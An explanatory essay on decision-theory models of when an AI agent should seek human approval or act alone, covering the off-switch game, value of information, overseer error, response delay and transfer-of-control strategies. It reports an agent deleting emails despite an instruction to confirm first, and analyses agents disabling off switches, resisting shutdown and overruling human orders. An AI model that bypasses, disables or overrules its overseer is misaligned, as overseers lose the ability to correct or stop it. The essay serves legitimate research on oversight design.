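# When an AI agent acts without waiting for human approval: the cost, accuracy and delay of oversight

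## The choice between asking and acting

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as sending email or changing files, whereas a chatbot only produces text for someone to read. Many agents can ask a human to approve an action before they take it. But the person has to spend time reading the request, may misjudge it, and may not be available when it arrives. Deciding when asking is worthwhile is a problem in decision theory, the study of rational choice under uncertainty, and AI safety researchers have built a family of models of it.

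In TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI* (2026), Markus Nispel describes an automated repair agent that finds a computer network fault, traces it to a misconfigured policy, checks that its fix stays within the operator's limits, and applies the fix. Suppose the agent has a fix ready at two in the morning, when the one engineer who could veto it is asleep. It can page her and wait, or apply the fix immediately. Acting immediately loses nothing if the fix is sound, but if the policy that looked misconfigured was a deliberate exception that only she knows about, the change could take the network down.

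People who run agents overnight already decide which tasks an agent should do without asking. Bret Greenstein of the consulting firm West Monroe told Fortune (2026) that an agent could reasonably scan LinkedIn messages while its user sleeps, but he was less sure about letting it answer customer feedback. An agent told to ask may still act without asking. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, instructed the agent OpenClaw to confirm before acting on her inbox. It deleted hundreds of emails anyway, and she could not stop it from her phone, according to ICAEW, a British accountancy institute, and TechRadar's *OpenClaw should terrify anyone who thinks AI agents are ready*. Yue's agent failed to follow an instruction, whereas the models below concern an agent that weighs whether to ask and finds that going ahead is better.

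The *overseer* is the human who can approve, correct or stop what the agent proposes. The agent *asks* when it proposes an action to her and waits for her answer before acting. It *acts without asking* when it carries out the action before she has had the chance to answer. It shows *deference* if it asks whenever an answer could matter and then follows the answer.

### Expected utility, belief and the value of information

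In this example, the network fix has a utility of +10 if it is right and −50 if it is wrong, and leaving the fault alone has a utility of 0. Utility measures how good an outcome is for the overseer, in arbitrary units. The agent's *prior belief*, before it hears from anyone, is that the fix has a 0.9 chance of being right.

*Expected utility* is the average of the possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. For the fix it is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4. An agent that maximises expected utility picks the option with the highest average, so if it has no way to ask, it applies the fix, even though the fix has a one in ten chance of doing serious damage.

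*Bayesian updating* is the standard rule for changing a belief when evidence comes in. The agent multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by how likely the evidence would be if that possibility were true, then rescales the results so they add up to one. If an automatic test raises a warning for 60% of bad fixes and 10% of good ones, then after a warning the agent compares 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 for a bad fix with 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for a good one. The chance that the fix is bad therefore rises from 0.1 to 0.4. The expected value of applying the fix is now 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 50 = −14, so the agent leaves the fault alone.

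With the test, the agent acts only when it gets no warning. It acts on a good fix in 81% of all cases and on a bad one in 4%, for an expected payoff of 8.1 − 2 = 6.1. Without the test, the expected payoff is 4. The difference of 2.1 is the *value of information*, which is the expected payoff of deciding after an answer minus that of deciding now, before any costs. All of this value comes from cases in which the warning changes the agent's choice, so a test that never changed the choice would be worth nothing, however much the agent learned from it.

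On standard assumptions, the value of free information can be zero but never negative. Philosophers call this Good's theorem, after a note I. J. Good published in 1967, though *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the logician Janina Hosiasson. The theorem holds because an agent that looks at the information first can pick the best option for each possible result, while an agent that doesn't look has to pick one option for all of them. The agent that looks can still pick that same option every time, so it does at least as well, and it does strictly better unless one option is best whatever the result.

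### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies this reasoning to human oversight. An agent with a fixed goal has a reason to resist shutdown, even if nobody programmed it to value its own survival, because it cannot reach the goal once it is off. The paper examines what would give an agent a reason to leave its off switch alone.

The game has two players, a robot and a human (here the agent and the overseer), and one proposed action. The agent moves first and has three moves:

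1. **Act.** The agent bypasses the overseer, for instance by disabling the switch, and carries out the action. The payoff is U.
2. **Ask.** The agent announces the action and waits. If the overseer lets it proceed, the payoff is U. If she switches the agent off, the payoff is 0.
3. **Switch itself off.** The payoff is 0.

U is the utility of the action to the overseer, and both players receive the same payoff. The overseer knows U, but the agent has only a probability distribution over it. The agent may be uncertain about what she wants or about a fact that she knows and it doesn't, like the deliberate exception in the network policy. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) point out in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* that the game fits any situation in which an agent can leave a decision to a human, with or without a literal switch.

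Now work out what asking is worth. A rational overseer approves the action when U is zero or more and stops it when U is negative. Asking therefore yields U in the good cases and 0 in the bad ones, which is max(U, 0), and its average is E[max(U, 0)], where E stands for the expectation under the agent's belief. Without asking, the agent must choose between acting, worth E[U], and doing nothing, worth 0. It takes the larger. So

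**value of asking = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)**

This value is never negative. max(U, 0) is always at least as large as both U and 0, so its average is at least as large as both E[U] and 0. The value is positive whenever the agent gives some probability to U being positive and some to U being negative.

In the network example, asking yields +10 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1, which averages 9. Acting now is worth 4, so the human's answer is worth the difference, 5.

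Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also write the value of asking as the smaller of two quantities: the expected gain forgone by never acting (0.9 × 10 = 9) and the expected loss from always acting (0.1 × 50 = 5). If the agent would otherwise act, the answer is worth the expected loss that a veto would prevent, and if it would otherwise do nothing, the answer is worth the expected gain that an approval would allow.

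The agent in the game keeps its switch because the overseer's choice depends on U, so a press is evidence that the action was bad. If lightning instead of a human tripped the switch half the time, regardless of U, waiting to see whether it struck would be worth half of 4, or 2, and the agent would do better to act at once.

The argument still holds for a very confident agent, but the value at stake shrinks fast. In the table, the payoffs stay at +10 and −50 while the agent's belief varies.

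| Probability that the fix is right | Best payoff without asking | Payoff after a perfect answer | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 (leaves it alone) | 5 | 5 |
| 5/6 (about 0.83) | 0 (indifferent) | 8.33 | 8.33 |
| 0.9 | 4 (acts) | 9 | 5 |
| 0.99 | 9.4 (acts) | 9.9 | 0.5 |
| 0.999 | 9.94 (acts) | 9.99 | 0.05 |

The user's answer is worth most when the agent is unsure whether to act. Neth (2025) illustrates this in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* with an example from Stuart Russell, in which an assistant considers booking an expensive hotel for its user. If the assistant thinks her utility from the booking is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60, booking outright has an expected utility of 10 and asking first has 18. If the range is −10 to 90, the expected utilities are 40 and 40.5, so the assistant still asks but gains only 0.5 by doing so.

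The agent calculates the value of asking from its own beliefs, which may be wrong. If it assigns a probability of 0.999 to fixes that succeed nine times in ten, it will value the overseer's answer at 0.05 when the answer is worth 5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore advise designers to represent uncertainty accurately, because overconfident agents are hard to correct. In the researchers' simulations, agents that were more uncertain than the facts warranted also produced less value.

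### What the result assumes

Four assumptions carry most of the weight.

- **The answer is free.** The formula subtracts nothing for the overseer's time or effort.
- **The answer is instant.** The action is worth as much after the wait as before it.
- **The answer is correct.** The overseer approves every good action and rejects every bad one.
- **The goal is shared.** The agent's payoff is the overseer's own utility, so it has nothing to gain from an action that she would rightly stop.

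The rest of the argument depends on the agent and its overseer sharing a goal. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes an agent that treats its goal as settled and sees human intervention as outside interference rather than as a possible correction.

A less obvious assumption is that the overseer is the only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that an agent with another source might disable its off switch, learn what it needs, and decide on its own. The automatic test has a milder effect of this kind. An agent that runs the test first can expect a payoff of 6.1 without anyone's help, so a perfect answer from the overseer adds 2.9 to its expected payoff, compared with 5 without the test, and a better test would reduce that gain further.

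Neth questions the decision theory behind Good's theorem, which assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update by Bayes's rule. An agent whose decision theory gives extra weight to the worst case can have reason to turn down free information, because evidence sometimes misleads. Exact Bayesian updating is also computationally intractable in general, so a realistic agent might reasonably doubt that it will update this way. Ahmed and Salow argue in *Don't Look Now* that the theorem may be false as it stands. In their view, the sound advice is to make one's act depend on the answer to a question, and looking for the answer first is rational only when it is a way of doing that.

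Neth also distinguishes learning the overseer's answer, after which the agent may still overrule it, from deferring to it, which gives up that option. The distinction matters only when the answer can be wrong. In the game above, the answer is certain to be right, so the agent has no reason to overrule it.

Neth is arguing against proofs that agents will *always* defer, and these are serious objections to any such proof. The four assumptions in the list seem to matter more for the practical question of when an agent asks, because real overseers routinely break the first three. Neth also notes that nothing in the transformer architecture behind today's language models obviously corresponds to maximising expected utility. All the formal models discussed here describe what a rational agent would do in a given position, and experiments are needed to show how far actual systems behave that way.

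### Corrigibility

An AI system is *corrigible* if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it or shut it down, even though a goal-directed agent would normally have incentives to resist. This definition comes from *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015). A corrigible agent also does not deceive or manipulate its programmers, repairs or at least reports broken safety measures, and stays correctable when it modifies itself or builds other agents. Work on shutdown often leaves out some of these requirements. For example, *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) leaves out deception and the repair of safety measures.

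Soares and colleagues doubted that uncertainty about utility could make an agent corrigible. Their example is an agent with the goal of maximising people's internal satisfaction, whose programmers expect to rein it in by telling it that they are dissatisfied. The agent is uncertain, so it investigates whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but it would still resist anyone who tried to switch it off to stop it drugging people. It is wrong about what it should be learning, and it does not treat the programmers' protests as evidence that the whole project is a mistake. The off-switch game avoids this outcome by assuming that the agent's payoff is the overseer's actual utility and that the agent reads her veto correctly. When these assumptions hold, the agent has its own reason to accept correction, but otherwise the value-of-information formula gives no protection.

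The later sections relax the assumptions one at a time. First, asking has a cost and the overseer makes mistakes. Then her answers take time to arrive, and then some actions cannot be undone. After that, the agent can choose how much to learn from her, can ask repeatedly and remember the answers, and has to compete with other requests for her attention. The off-switch game also assumes that she looks at every request. *The Oversight Game* (2025), which contains the off-switch game as a special case, lets her choose whether to look. The last assumption to be relaxed is that the agent and the overseer share a goal, and that section covers agents that act early to escape a veto or to beat a rival. Experiments then show how language models respond when asking has a cost, and the formal models together give the accuracy and response time at which an agent keeps asking.

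## What a question costs and how good the answer is

Paging the network engineer at two in the morning costs her sleep, and probably some of the next day's work. Because she and the agent share a payoff, her loss is also the agent's. Let c, the *query cost*, be the price of one question, and set it at 0.6 in the network example, where a good fix brings +10. The agent should then ask only if

**value of information > c**

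A perfect answer is worth 5 to an agent that is 90% sure of its fix, so the agent pages her, for a net gain of 4.4. An agent that is 99% sure would gain only 0.5 from the same answer, so it applies the fix without asking. Over a hundred such fixes, asking every time would lose 60 and prevent, on average, one failure that would lose 50. With these payoffs, asking is worthwhile if the agent's confidence is between 6% and 98.8%. Below that range the agent leaves the fault alone, and above it the agent applies the fix, in both cases without asking.

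*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes language-model systems that use the same rule. They hand a case to an expert when the model's own expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus the query cost. Compared with a perfect decision, applying the network fix loses 5 on average and a flawless engineer loses nothing, so the agent compares 5 with the query cost of 0.6. The survey also covers agents that ask a clarifying question when the expected *information gain*, the reduction in their uncertainty about what the user wants, exceeds the cost of the interaction. The two rules can lead to different decisions, because an answer may remove a lot of uncertainty without changing the best action.

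*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) models two costs. The agent incurs a query cost for every question, while the overseer incurs an examination cost only if she looks at the request. If she would look, the agent asks once the probability of harm exceeds the query cost divided by the net benefit of a shutdown (the harm it prevents minus the examination cost). With a query cost of 0.6, a harm of 50 and no examination cost, that threshold is 1.2%, which matches the 98.8% limit above.

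The value of a perfect answer is also the most that any overseer's answer can be worth. Health economists call this value the *expected value of perfect information*, and *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* describes it as an upper bound on the expected gain from new evidence. For an agent that is 90% sure of the network fix, an answer is worth at most 5, however good the engineer is.

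### How confidence lowers the value of asking

Most actions can turn out in more than two ways. Suppose the agent's belief about U follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean m and standard deviation s, so that m is what the agent expects the action to be worth and s is how unsure it is. A perfect answer is then worth

**s·φ(m/s) − |m|·Φ(−|m|/s)**

φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. The formula is derived from the one for the off-switch game. When U is normally distributed, E[max(U, 0)] equals m·Φ(m/s) + s·φ(m/s), and subtracting the larger of m and 0 gives the expression above. *Closed-Form Solution of the Unit Normal Loss Integral in 2 Dimensions* (Lee, Gustafson and Sadatsafavi, 2023) traces the integral behind the formula to work by Raiffa and Schlaifer in the 1960s.

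Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a more general version that allows for human error, and their proof shows what each term means. For an agent that would otherwise act, the second term is what it would lose if the overseer vetoed actions as often as she does now, but at random. The first term is what it gains because she vetoes bad actions rather than random ones.

The network fix has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 18. If the agent's belief is normally distributed with those figures, the answer is worth 5.36, close to the 5 in the two-outcome version. With the mean still at 4, the value drops to 1.58 at a standard deviation of 8, 0.33 at 4 and 0.017 at 2. At c = 0.6, the agent stops asking once the standard deviation falls to about 5. Raising the mean also lowers the value, to 0.15 at a mean of 36 and a standard deviation of 18.

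An agent certain of U has a spread of zero, so the answer has no value to it. It is indifferent between asking and acting when asking is free, and stops asking at any positive cost. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) includes a version of the game that subtracts a cost from the payoff of deferring, and an agent certain of U has no reason to defer in that version either.

A designer could keep the agent asking for approval by making it less sure than the evidence warrants. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this wasted more value when the agent had more actions to choose from.

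### Asking before every step

In 2022 the AI safety researchers Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave tested how much the off-switch result depends on its assumptions by relaxing three of them in turn: that the game lasts one round, that the human is rational, and that feedback is free. In their *conditional off-switch game*, the agent can propose a plan instead of a single action, and the plan can include further questions, such as "do this, ask again, and stop if the answer is no".

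If the game has many rounds and the human vetoes the agent's first proposal, the agent may ignore the instruction to switch off and propose something else, because its next idea might still be good. Freedman and Gleave fix this by letting the human answer "wait" as well as "stop". Long plans are harder to judge than single steps, which is a problem if the human makes mistakes. For this, they suggest letting her approve only plans that require the agent to ask again before each small step.

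But with the second repair, the number of questions grows in proportion to the length of the plan, so the third assumption matters much more. If the network fix took 20 steps and each approval cost 0.6, the approvals would cost 12, more than a good fix is worth, so the best plan would leave out some of the questions.

People disagree about whether an agent that follows such a plan is still corrigible. The agent still values feedback and switches off if the human tells it to, but skipping a question looks incorrigible because acting without asking bypasses the off switch in the original game. Freedman and Gleave describe a household robot that checks whether it should shut off before it picks up a mug or touches a cushion. It would probably never do anything unwanted, but it would be practically useless. Gleave would rather have an assistant that asks only when it is really uncertain, as long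 as its uncertainty is *calibrated*, meaning that things it believes with 90% confidence turn out true about 90% of the time. The two researchers suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree.

Gleave's argument seems to depend mainly on its condition about calibration. The overconfident agent described earlier values the engineer's answer at 0.05 instead of 5. With no query cost, it would still ask, and it would soon learn from her vetoes that it was wrong about its success rate. At c = 0.6 it never asks, so it forgoes 4.4 on every fix and misses the evidence that would correct it. A small query cost therefore does little harm when the agent is calibrated but can remove the main check on one that isn't. Gleave concedes that a badly wrong model is a real problem, since an assistant convinced that its user loves vanilla ice cream might attribute her plea for chocolate to a bias.

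### When the overseer can be wrong

The engineer may misread the request, or forget why she made the exception, and an overseer with many requests to answer also gets tired. Let q, the *answer accuracy*, be the probability that she approves a good fix, and suppose for now that she rejects a bad one with the same probability. An agent that does what she says can expect

**0.9 × 10 × q − 0.1 × 50 × (1 − q) = 14q − 5**

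Acting without asking yields 4, so when c = 0, asking is worthwhile only if q is above 9/14, or about 0.643. When c = 0.6, the threshold rises to 9.6/14, or about 0.686. If her answer is no better than a coin toss, following it yields 2, half of what the agent would get by acting without asking.

How accurate the overseer must be for asking to be worthwhile depends on how sure the agent already is. Let G be the expected gain the agent misses by never acting (9 here) and L the expected loss from always acting (5 here). The overseer's accuracy must exceed (max(G, L) + c) / (G + L).

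| Probability that the fix is right | Accuracy needed if asking is free | Accuracy needed at c = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.833 | 0.853 |
| 5/6 (about 0.83) | 0.5 | 0.536 |
| 0.9 | 0.643 | 0.686 |
| 0.95 | 0.792 | 0.842 |
| 0.98 | 0.907 | 0.963 |
| 0.99 | 0.952 | no accuracy is enough |

An agent that gets better at its job can stop consulting an overseer whose skill hasn't changed, because its fixes are now right more often. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that an agent certain of U won't consult a fallible overseer even when asking takes no time or money, because her answer could only change a right choice to a wrong one.

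People make some mistakes more often than others. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model a *noisily rational* human, who errs most when little is at stake. She approves an action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where β measures her noise. At a β of zero she is always right, and as β grows her answers approach a coin toss. In the network example, at a β of 20 she approves 62% of good fixes and 8% of bad ones, and asking yields 5.2. At a β of 40 she approves 56% and 22%, asking yields 3.9, and the agent does better to act without asking. Their illustration is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to offer the child an off switch, because the car is fairly sure what it should do and the child is a very poor judge of its driving.

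People may not make fewer errors as the stakes rise, though it is convenient to assume they do. A fix that silently disables a backup system could be very harmful and still look fine to a sleepy engineer.

Wängberg and colleagues drop both the bell curve and this error rule. They show that five numbers settle the agent's choice whatever the shape of its beliefs:

- the probability that the action is good
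- its average payoff if it is good
- its average payoff if it is bad
- the probability that the human decides correctly when it is good
- the probability that she decides correctly when it is bad

The expected payoff of asking is the gain from good actions that the overseer approves minus the loss from bad actions that she approves. (The second term is misprinted in the theorem but correct in the proof.) Acting without asking is better if the expected gain from good actions she would veto exceeds the expected loss from bad actions she would veto. If her accuracy is q on both good and bad actions, this again gives 9/14 for the network fix, but overseers with unequal accuracies can differ a lot.

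| Overseer | Good fixes approved | Bad fixes rejected | Answers that are right | Payoff of asking, before costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100% | 0% | 90% | 4 |
| Approves all good fixes, catches a few bad ones | 100% | 20% | 92% | 5 |
| Equally accurate on both | 70% | 70% | 70% | 4.8 |
| Very cautious | 60% | 100% | 64% | 5.4 |
| Rejects everything | 0% | 100% | 10% | 0 |

A single accuracy figure, such as the share of requests an overseer judges correctly, is a poor guide to whether an agent should ask her. The engineer who approves everything is right nine times out of ten, but paging her doesn't help because the agent would have acted anyway. The very cautious engineer is worth paging even though she is right far less often.

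Even a perfectly rational overseer can give wrong answers if the agent's request leaves out something the agent knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) gives the example of a user who wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows which version its deletion code fits. If the assistant always waits for her decision, her best policy is to allow the code on version 2.0 and block it on version 1.0, even when it would have worked. The best joint policy is for the assistant to run code that fits version 1.0 without asking, although half the time her computer will be running version 2.0. If the assistant could tell her which version the code fits, she could decide correctly every time.

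### Whether to obey a doubtful answer

An agent that gets a doubtful answer could also overrule it. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a robot that receives an order at every step and decides whether to carry it out. The human knows what she wants but her orders are noisy, and the robot infers her preferences from the orders it has seen. The researchers compare this robot with one that always obeys and call the difference in expected reward the *autonomy advantage*.

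A robot that makes the best use of its evidence provably never does worse on average than one that always obeys. The two behave identically only if the human is perfectly rational, so any advantage must come from disobeying some of her orders. As it sees more orders, the robot learns what she wants and eventually follows an order only when it is the best one available. In the long run, the advantage is larger when the human is more erratic, but it takes longer to appear because her orders are weaker evidence of what she wants.

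These proofs assume that the robot has the right model of the human. In simulations, Milli and colleagues gave some robots a model that left out features of an action that the human cared about. These robots disobeyed too often and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than a blindly obedient robot. The network agent would have the first problem if its model couldn't represent a deliberate exception. It would then have to treat the engineer's veto as an error, and the more vetoes she gave, the less competent she would seem.

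How the robot infers the human's preferences also matters. One simple method ignores prior beliefs and picks the preferences that make her orders most probable. A robot that uses this method and limits how strong the preferences can be will follow her first order if any preferences could justify it. It also acts the same way even if it misjudges how reliably her orders reflect her preferences. The theoretically optimal robot has neither safeguard.

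Milli and colleagues propose a way for a robot to test its model of human preferences. The robot obeys for an initial period, ten orders in their simulation, and checks for each order whether the preferences it infers from that order alone would have led it to obey. If the share of orders it would have obeyed is well below one, its model is probably missing something, and it keeps obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders but that, for now, designers should make them err on the side of obedience.

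### Why a little accuracy can be worth nothing

Suppose the network agent can overrule the engineer. If q is 0.6 and she vetoes the fix, Bayes's rule lowers the agent's confidence from 0.9 to 0.857. The agent still applies the fix, because it breaks even at 5/6, or about 0.833. If q is 0.7, a veto lowers the agent's confidence to 0.794, and it leaves the fault alone. The crossing point is again q = 9/14. Below that, asking is worth nothing because neither answer changes what the agent does. Above it, the value of asking rises as 14q − 9, reaching 5 when q is 1. Training an engineer from an accuracy of 0.5 to 0.6 would therefore give this agent no more reason to ask her.

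*Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (De Lara and Gossner, 2019) describes the flat stretch in general terms. An agent's *confidence set* contains every belief at which the choices that are best now would still be best. Information has positive value if and only if it has some chance of moving the agent's belief out of that set. For the network agent, the set consists of all probabilities of 5/6 or more.

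Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1984 that the first small amount of information often has no marginal value. *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2001) sets out the theorem's conditions. The theorem assumes finitely many possible states of the world and finitely many signals, whose probabilities change smoothly as the information improves from nothing. It also assumes that the agent's best choice changes continuously with the amount of information and, when there is no information, is the same whatever the signal.

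Under these conditions the value of information starts out flat. If the information is useful at all, there must then be a range over which each further unit is worth more than the last, which economists call a *nonconcavity*. Buyers of such information don't buy small amounts, and their demand jumps as the price changes. If the network agent could buy accuracy at a constant price per point, it would buy none if going from 0.5 to 1 cost more than 5 in total, and all of it if it cost less.

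The flat stretch disappears if the agent starts out undecided. At a confidence of exactly 5/6, the network agent is indifferent between applying the fix and leaving the fault alone, so any accuracy above 0.5 helps it choose. Chade and Schlee give a similar example. De Lara and Gossner add the case of an agent that can adjust its action by degrees. In their insurance example, a small piece of news has no value to someone whose risk is too low to make insurance worthwhile. For someone on the verge of buying, its value is proportional to the size of the news. For someone already insured who can adjust their cover, its value is proportional to the square of that size, which is positive but very small for small news.

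The theorem can also fail when information comes as a rare but decisive signal. Suppose an engineer vetoes a fix only when she is sure it is bad, and catches a share r of the bad fixes. She never blocks a good fix, so asking her yields 4 + 5r and her answer is worth 5r, which is positive if she catches any bad fixes at all. At c = 0.6, she is worth paging once r exceeds 0.12. An engineer who is as likely to block a good fix as to approve a bad one has to be right 68.6% of the time to be worth paging.

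How much the Radner-Stiglitz result matters for real overseers depends on which of these engineers they resemble. Chade and Schlee extend the theorem to settings with infinitely many states and signals, but they call their conditions strong and say the result holds only when the kinds of information available are severely limited. The result does not arise in several earlier models, which measure information by the number of independent observations and find diminishing returns throughout. But Chade and Schlee construct a case with the same kind of observations in which each further one is worth more than the last, and they doubt that anyone will prove diminishing returns in general. If the first unit of information has a positive marginal cost and no marginal value, the agent still prefers "a lot or nothing" however the units are rescaled.

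Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, varies the form of information the agent receives instead of the units in which it is measured. He measures the amount of information by how far it is expected to move the agent's beliefs, for instance by the reduction in entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. If the agent receives the most useful form of information for its decision at each amount, the first small amount always has a positive marginal value, whereas with the least useful form the marginal value at zero is almost always zero. An agent that chooses what to learn from its overseer, as in the models of rational inattention discussed later, can therefore start by learning about the rare veto that would change its decision.

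## What delay does to the decision

An engineer who is asleep when the agent pages her may take hours to answer. Suppose she judges 90% of fixes correctly (q = 0.9). Following her answer is then worth 7.6, before subtracting anything for the page or the wait. Applying the fix at once is worth 4, so her answer adds 3.6. Paging her reduces that gain by 0.6, so waiting for her answer is better only if the delay loses less than 3.0.

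*Latency* is the time between a question and its answer, and the *waiting cost*, w, is the loss per unit of time while the action is on hold. Say the agent keeps traffic on a rented backup line until someone decides about the fix, at 0.5 an hour. Asking is then worthwhile only if

**7.6 − 0.6 − 0.5 × (mean response time in hours) > 4**

so the mean response time must be under 6 hours. Only the mean matters, because every hour costs the same. An engineer who always takes five hours is as worth paging as one who usually answers in minutes and occasionally takes two days, if their averages are equal and the agent always waits for the answer.

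The agent can also lose the chance to act while it waits. Suppose it can apply the fix only during a lull in traffic, which is equally likely to end at any moment, and that the payoff is 0 once the lull ends. If the engineer is also equally likely to answer at any moment, the chance that she answers before the lull ends is L/(L + R), where L is the mean length of the lull and R is her mean response time. With no query cost and no waiting cost, the agent should ask only if 7.6 × L/(L + R) is more than 4, so R must be less than 0.9 × L. If the lull lasts two hours on average, her mean response time must be less than 1 hour 48 minutes. A query cost of 0.6 lowers the limit on R to about 0.65 × L.

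With expiry, the spread of response times matters too. If the engineer always took R to respond, the limit would be 0.64 × L even if questions were free. Variation helps the agent here because early answers gain more than late ones lose.

The risk that an answer will come too late gives an agent a reason not to ask only if it would act without asking. An agent that is 80% sure of its fix would leave the fault alone if it didn't ask, and get 0. If asking carries no penalty, the agent should ask however slow the engineer is, because any chance of an answer in time is a gain.

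### Horvitz on acting, asking and doing nothing

This way of choosing between acting and asking goes back to research on office software in the late 1990s. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read a user's email and offered to schedule meetings. A classifier trained on about 1,000 messages estimated the probability that the user wanted this help. LookOut could then do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment.

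The expected utility of each option is a straight line when plotted against that probability, and the program picks the option with the highest value. Asking about an unwanted appointment usually does less harm than creating it, but asking about a wanted one is usually a little worse than creating it. The best option therefore changes at two thresholds. LookOut did nothing below the lower one, acted above the upper one, and asked in between. Users could set both thresholds.

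The network agent has two thresholds of the same kind, and they get closer together when the engineer is slower. In the table, q is fixed at 0.9, the query cost at 0.6 and the waiting cost at 0.5 an hour.

| Mean response time | Leaves the fault alone below | Applies the fix without asking above |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 40% sure | 96.5% sure |
| 1 hour | 43.6% | 95.4% |
| 6 hours | 61.4% | 90% |
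| 12 hours | 82.9% | 83.5% |
| More than about 12.1 hours | never asks | never asks |

A companion paper, *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 1999), defines the *expected cost of delayed action* as the value of the best action now minus the value of the best action at some later time. For email, it assumes that each class of message loses value at a constant rate until the user reads it. The system should alert the user now if the value lost by waiting for her to find the message herself exceeds the cost of interrupting her.

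The network agent can use this rule to decide whether to page the engineer or leave her a message. If a message costs her 0.1 and a page costs her 0.6, paging is better whenever it gets her answer more than an hour sooner.

LookOut also had a timeout. If the user ignored its question, it eventually made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. It waited longer when it was more confident that she wanted the help. But the calculation that chose between asking and acting didn't include the chance that she wouldn't answer.

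### Transfer-of-control strategies

In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) objected to treating the handover of a decision as a single, final choice, where the agent either decides alone or asks a human and waits indefinitely. Their agent instead picks a *transfer-of-control strategy*, a planned sequence of handovers that it follows until someone makes the decision. For example, H(5)A gives the human five minutes to decide, after which the agent decides. A strategy can also include actions that allow more time for the decision, such as postponing a meeting, which are written as D.

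Four things determine what a strategy is worth:

- **Decision quality, EQ(t).** This is the expected payoff of a decision that a given person or agent makes at time t. It can change as they learn more.
- **Response time, P(t).** This is the probability density of an answer arriving at time t.
- **Wait cost, W(t).** This is the total cost of having no decision until time t. It never falls, and it stops growing at a deadline, after which the damage is done.
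- **Buying time.** A D action has a fixed price and moves the agent back to an earlier, cheaper point on the wait-cost curve.

A decision that arrives at time t is worth its quality minus the wait cost so far. The expected utility of a strategy averages this over all the times at which a decision might arrive:

**EU = ∫ P(t) × [EQ(t) − W(t)] dt**

For a strategy with several stages, the integral splits into one piece per stage. If the human has until time T and the agent then decides, the expected utility is

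**∫₀ᵀ P(t) × [EQ_H(t) − W(t)] dt + Pr(no answer by T) × [EQ_A(T) − W(T)]**

where EQ_H is the quality of the human's decision and EQ_A that of the agent's.

In the network example, EQ_H is 7.6, EQ_A is 4 and W(t) is 0.5t. Suppose the engineer is equally likely to answer at any moment, with a mean response time of m hours. The chance of an answer by time T is then 1 − e^(−T/m), and the fix is on hold for m × (1 − e^(−T/m)) hours on average. After subtracting the query cost, which the researchers' formula leaves out, the strategy is worth

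**3.4 + (3.6 − 0.5m) × (1 − e^(−T/m))**

The table compares three strategies for mean response times of five minutes, one hour and two days.

| Mean response time | Act at once | Give her five minutes, then act | Wait until she answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 4 | 5.65 | 6.96 |
| 1 hour | 4 | 3.65 | 6.5 |
| 2 days | 4 | 3.36 | −17 |

If the engineer takes an hour on average to reply, asking her and waiting only five minutes is worse than not asking. The agent wakes her up but has only an 8% chance of hearing from her before it goes ahead.

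### When to take the decision back

The five-minute limit is never the best choice in the table, and changing its length would not make it one. The time limit T appears only in the factor 1 − e^(−T/m), which grows as T grows. If the other factor, 3.6 − 0.5m, is positive, waiting longer is always better, so the agent should wait until the human responds. If it is negative, any waiting makes the result worse, so the agent should not ask.

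Scerri and colleagues prove the general version of this as their Lemma 1. The agent should plan to take the decision back if and only if there is some time t at which

**expected further wait cost from t onwards > EQ_H(t) − EQ_A(t)**

The left side is what the agent expects to lose from t onwards by leaving the decision with the human, given that she hasn't answered yet. The right side is how much better her decision would be than the agent's own. The agent has more reason to take the decision back when losses grow faster, when the two decisions are closer in quality, or when the human is less likely to respond.

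If the human's response rate is constant and each hour of waiting costs no more than the last, an agent that was right to ask should therefore wait indefinitely. With a constant response rate, the time already spent waiting doesn't change how much longer the answer is expected to take. If the engineer takes an hour on average and hasn't answered after ten hours, the expected remaining wait is still one hour, which costs 0.5, and her answer is still worth 3.6 more than the agent's own decision. The agent can't recover the 5 units already spent on the backup line, whatever it does next.

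The agent also can't recover the query cost once it has paged an engineer. It should therefore page her only if her mean response time is under 6 hours, but after paging her it should keep waiting as long as the mean is under 7.2 hours. If it learns after paging her that she averages 6.5 hours, it should keep waiting, even though it should not have paged her had it known this beforehand.

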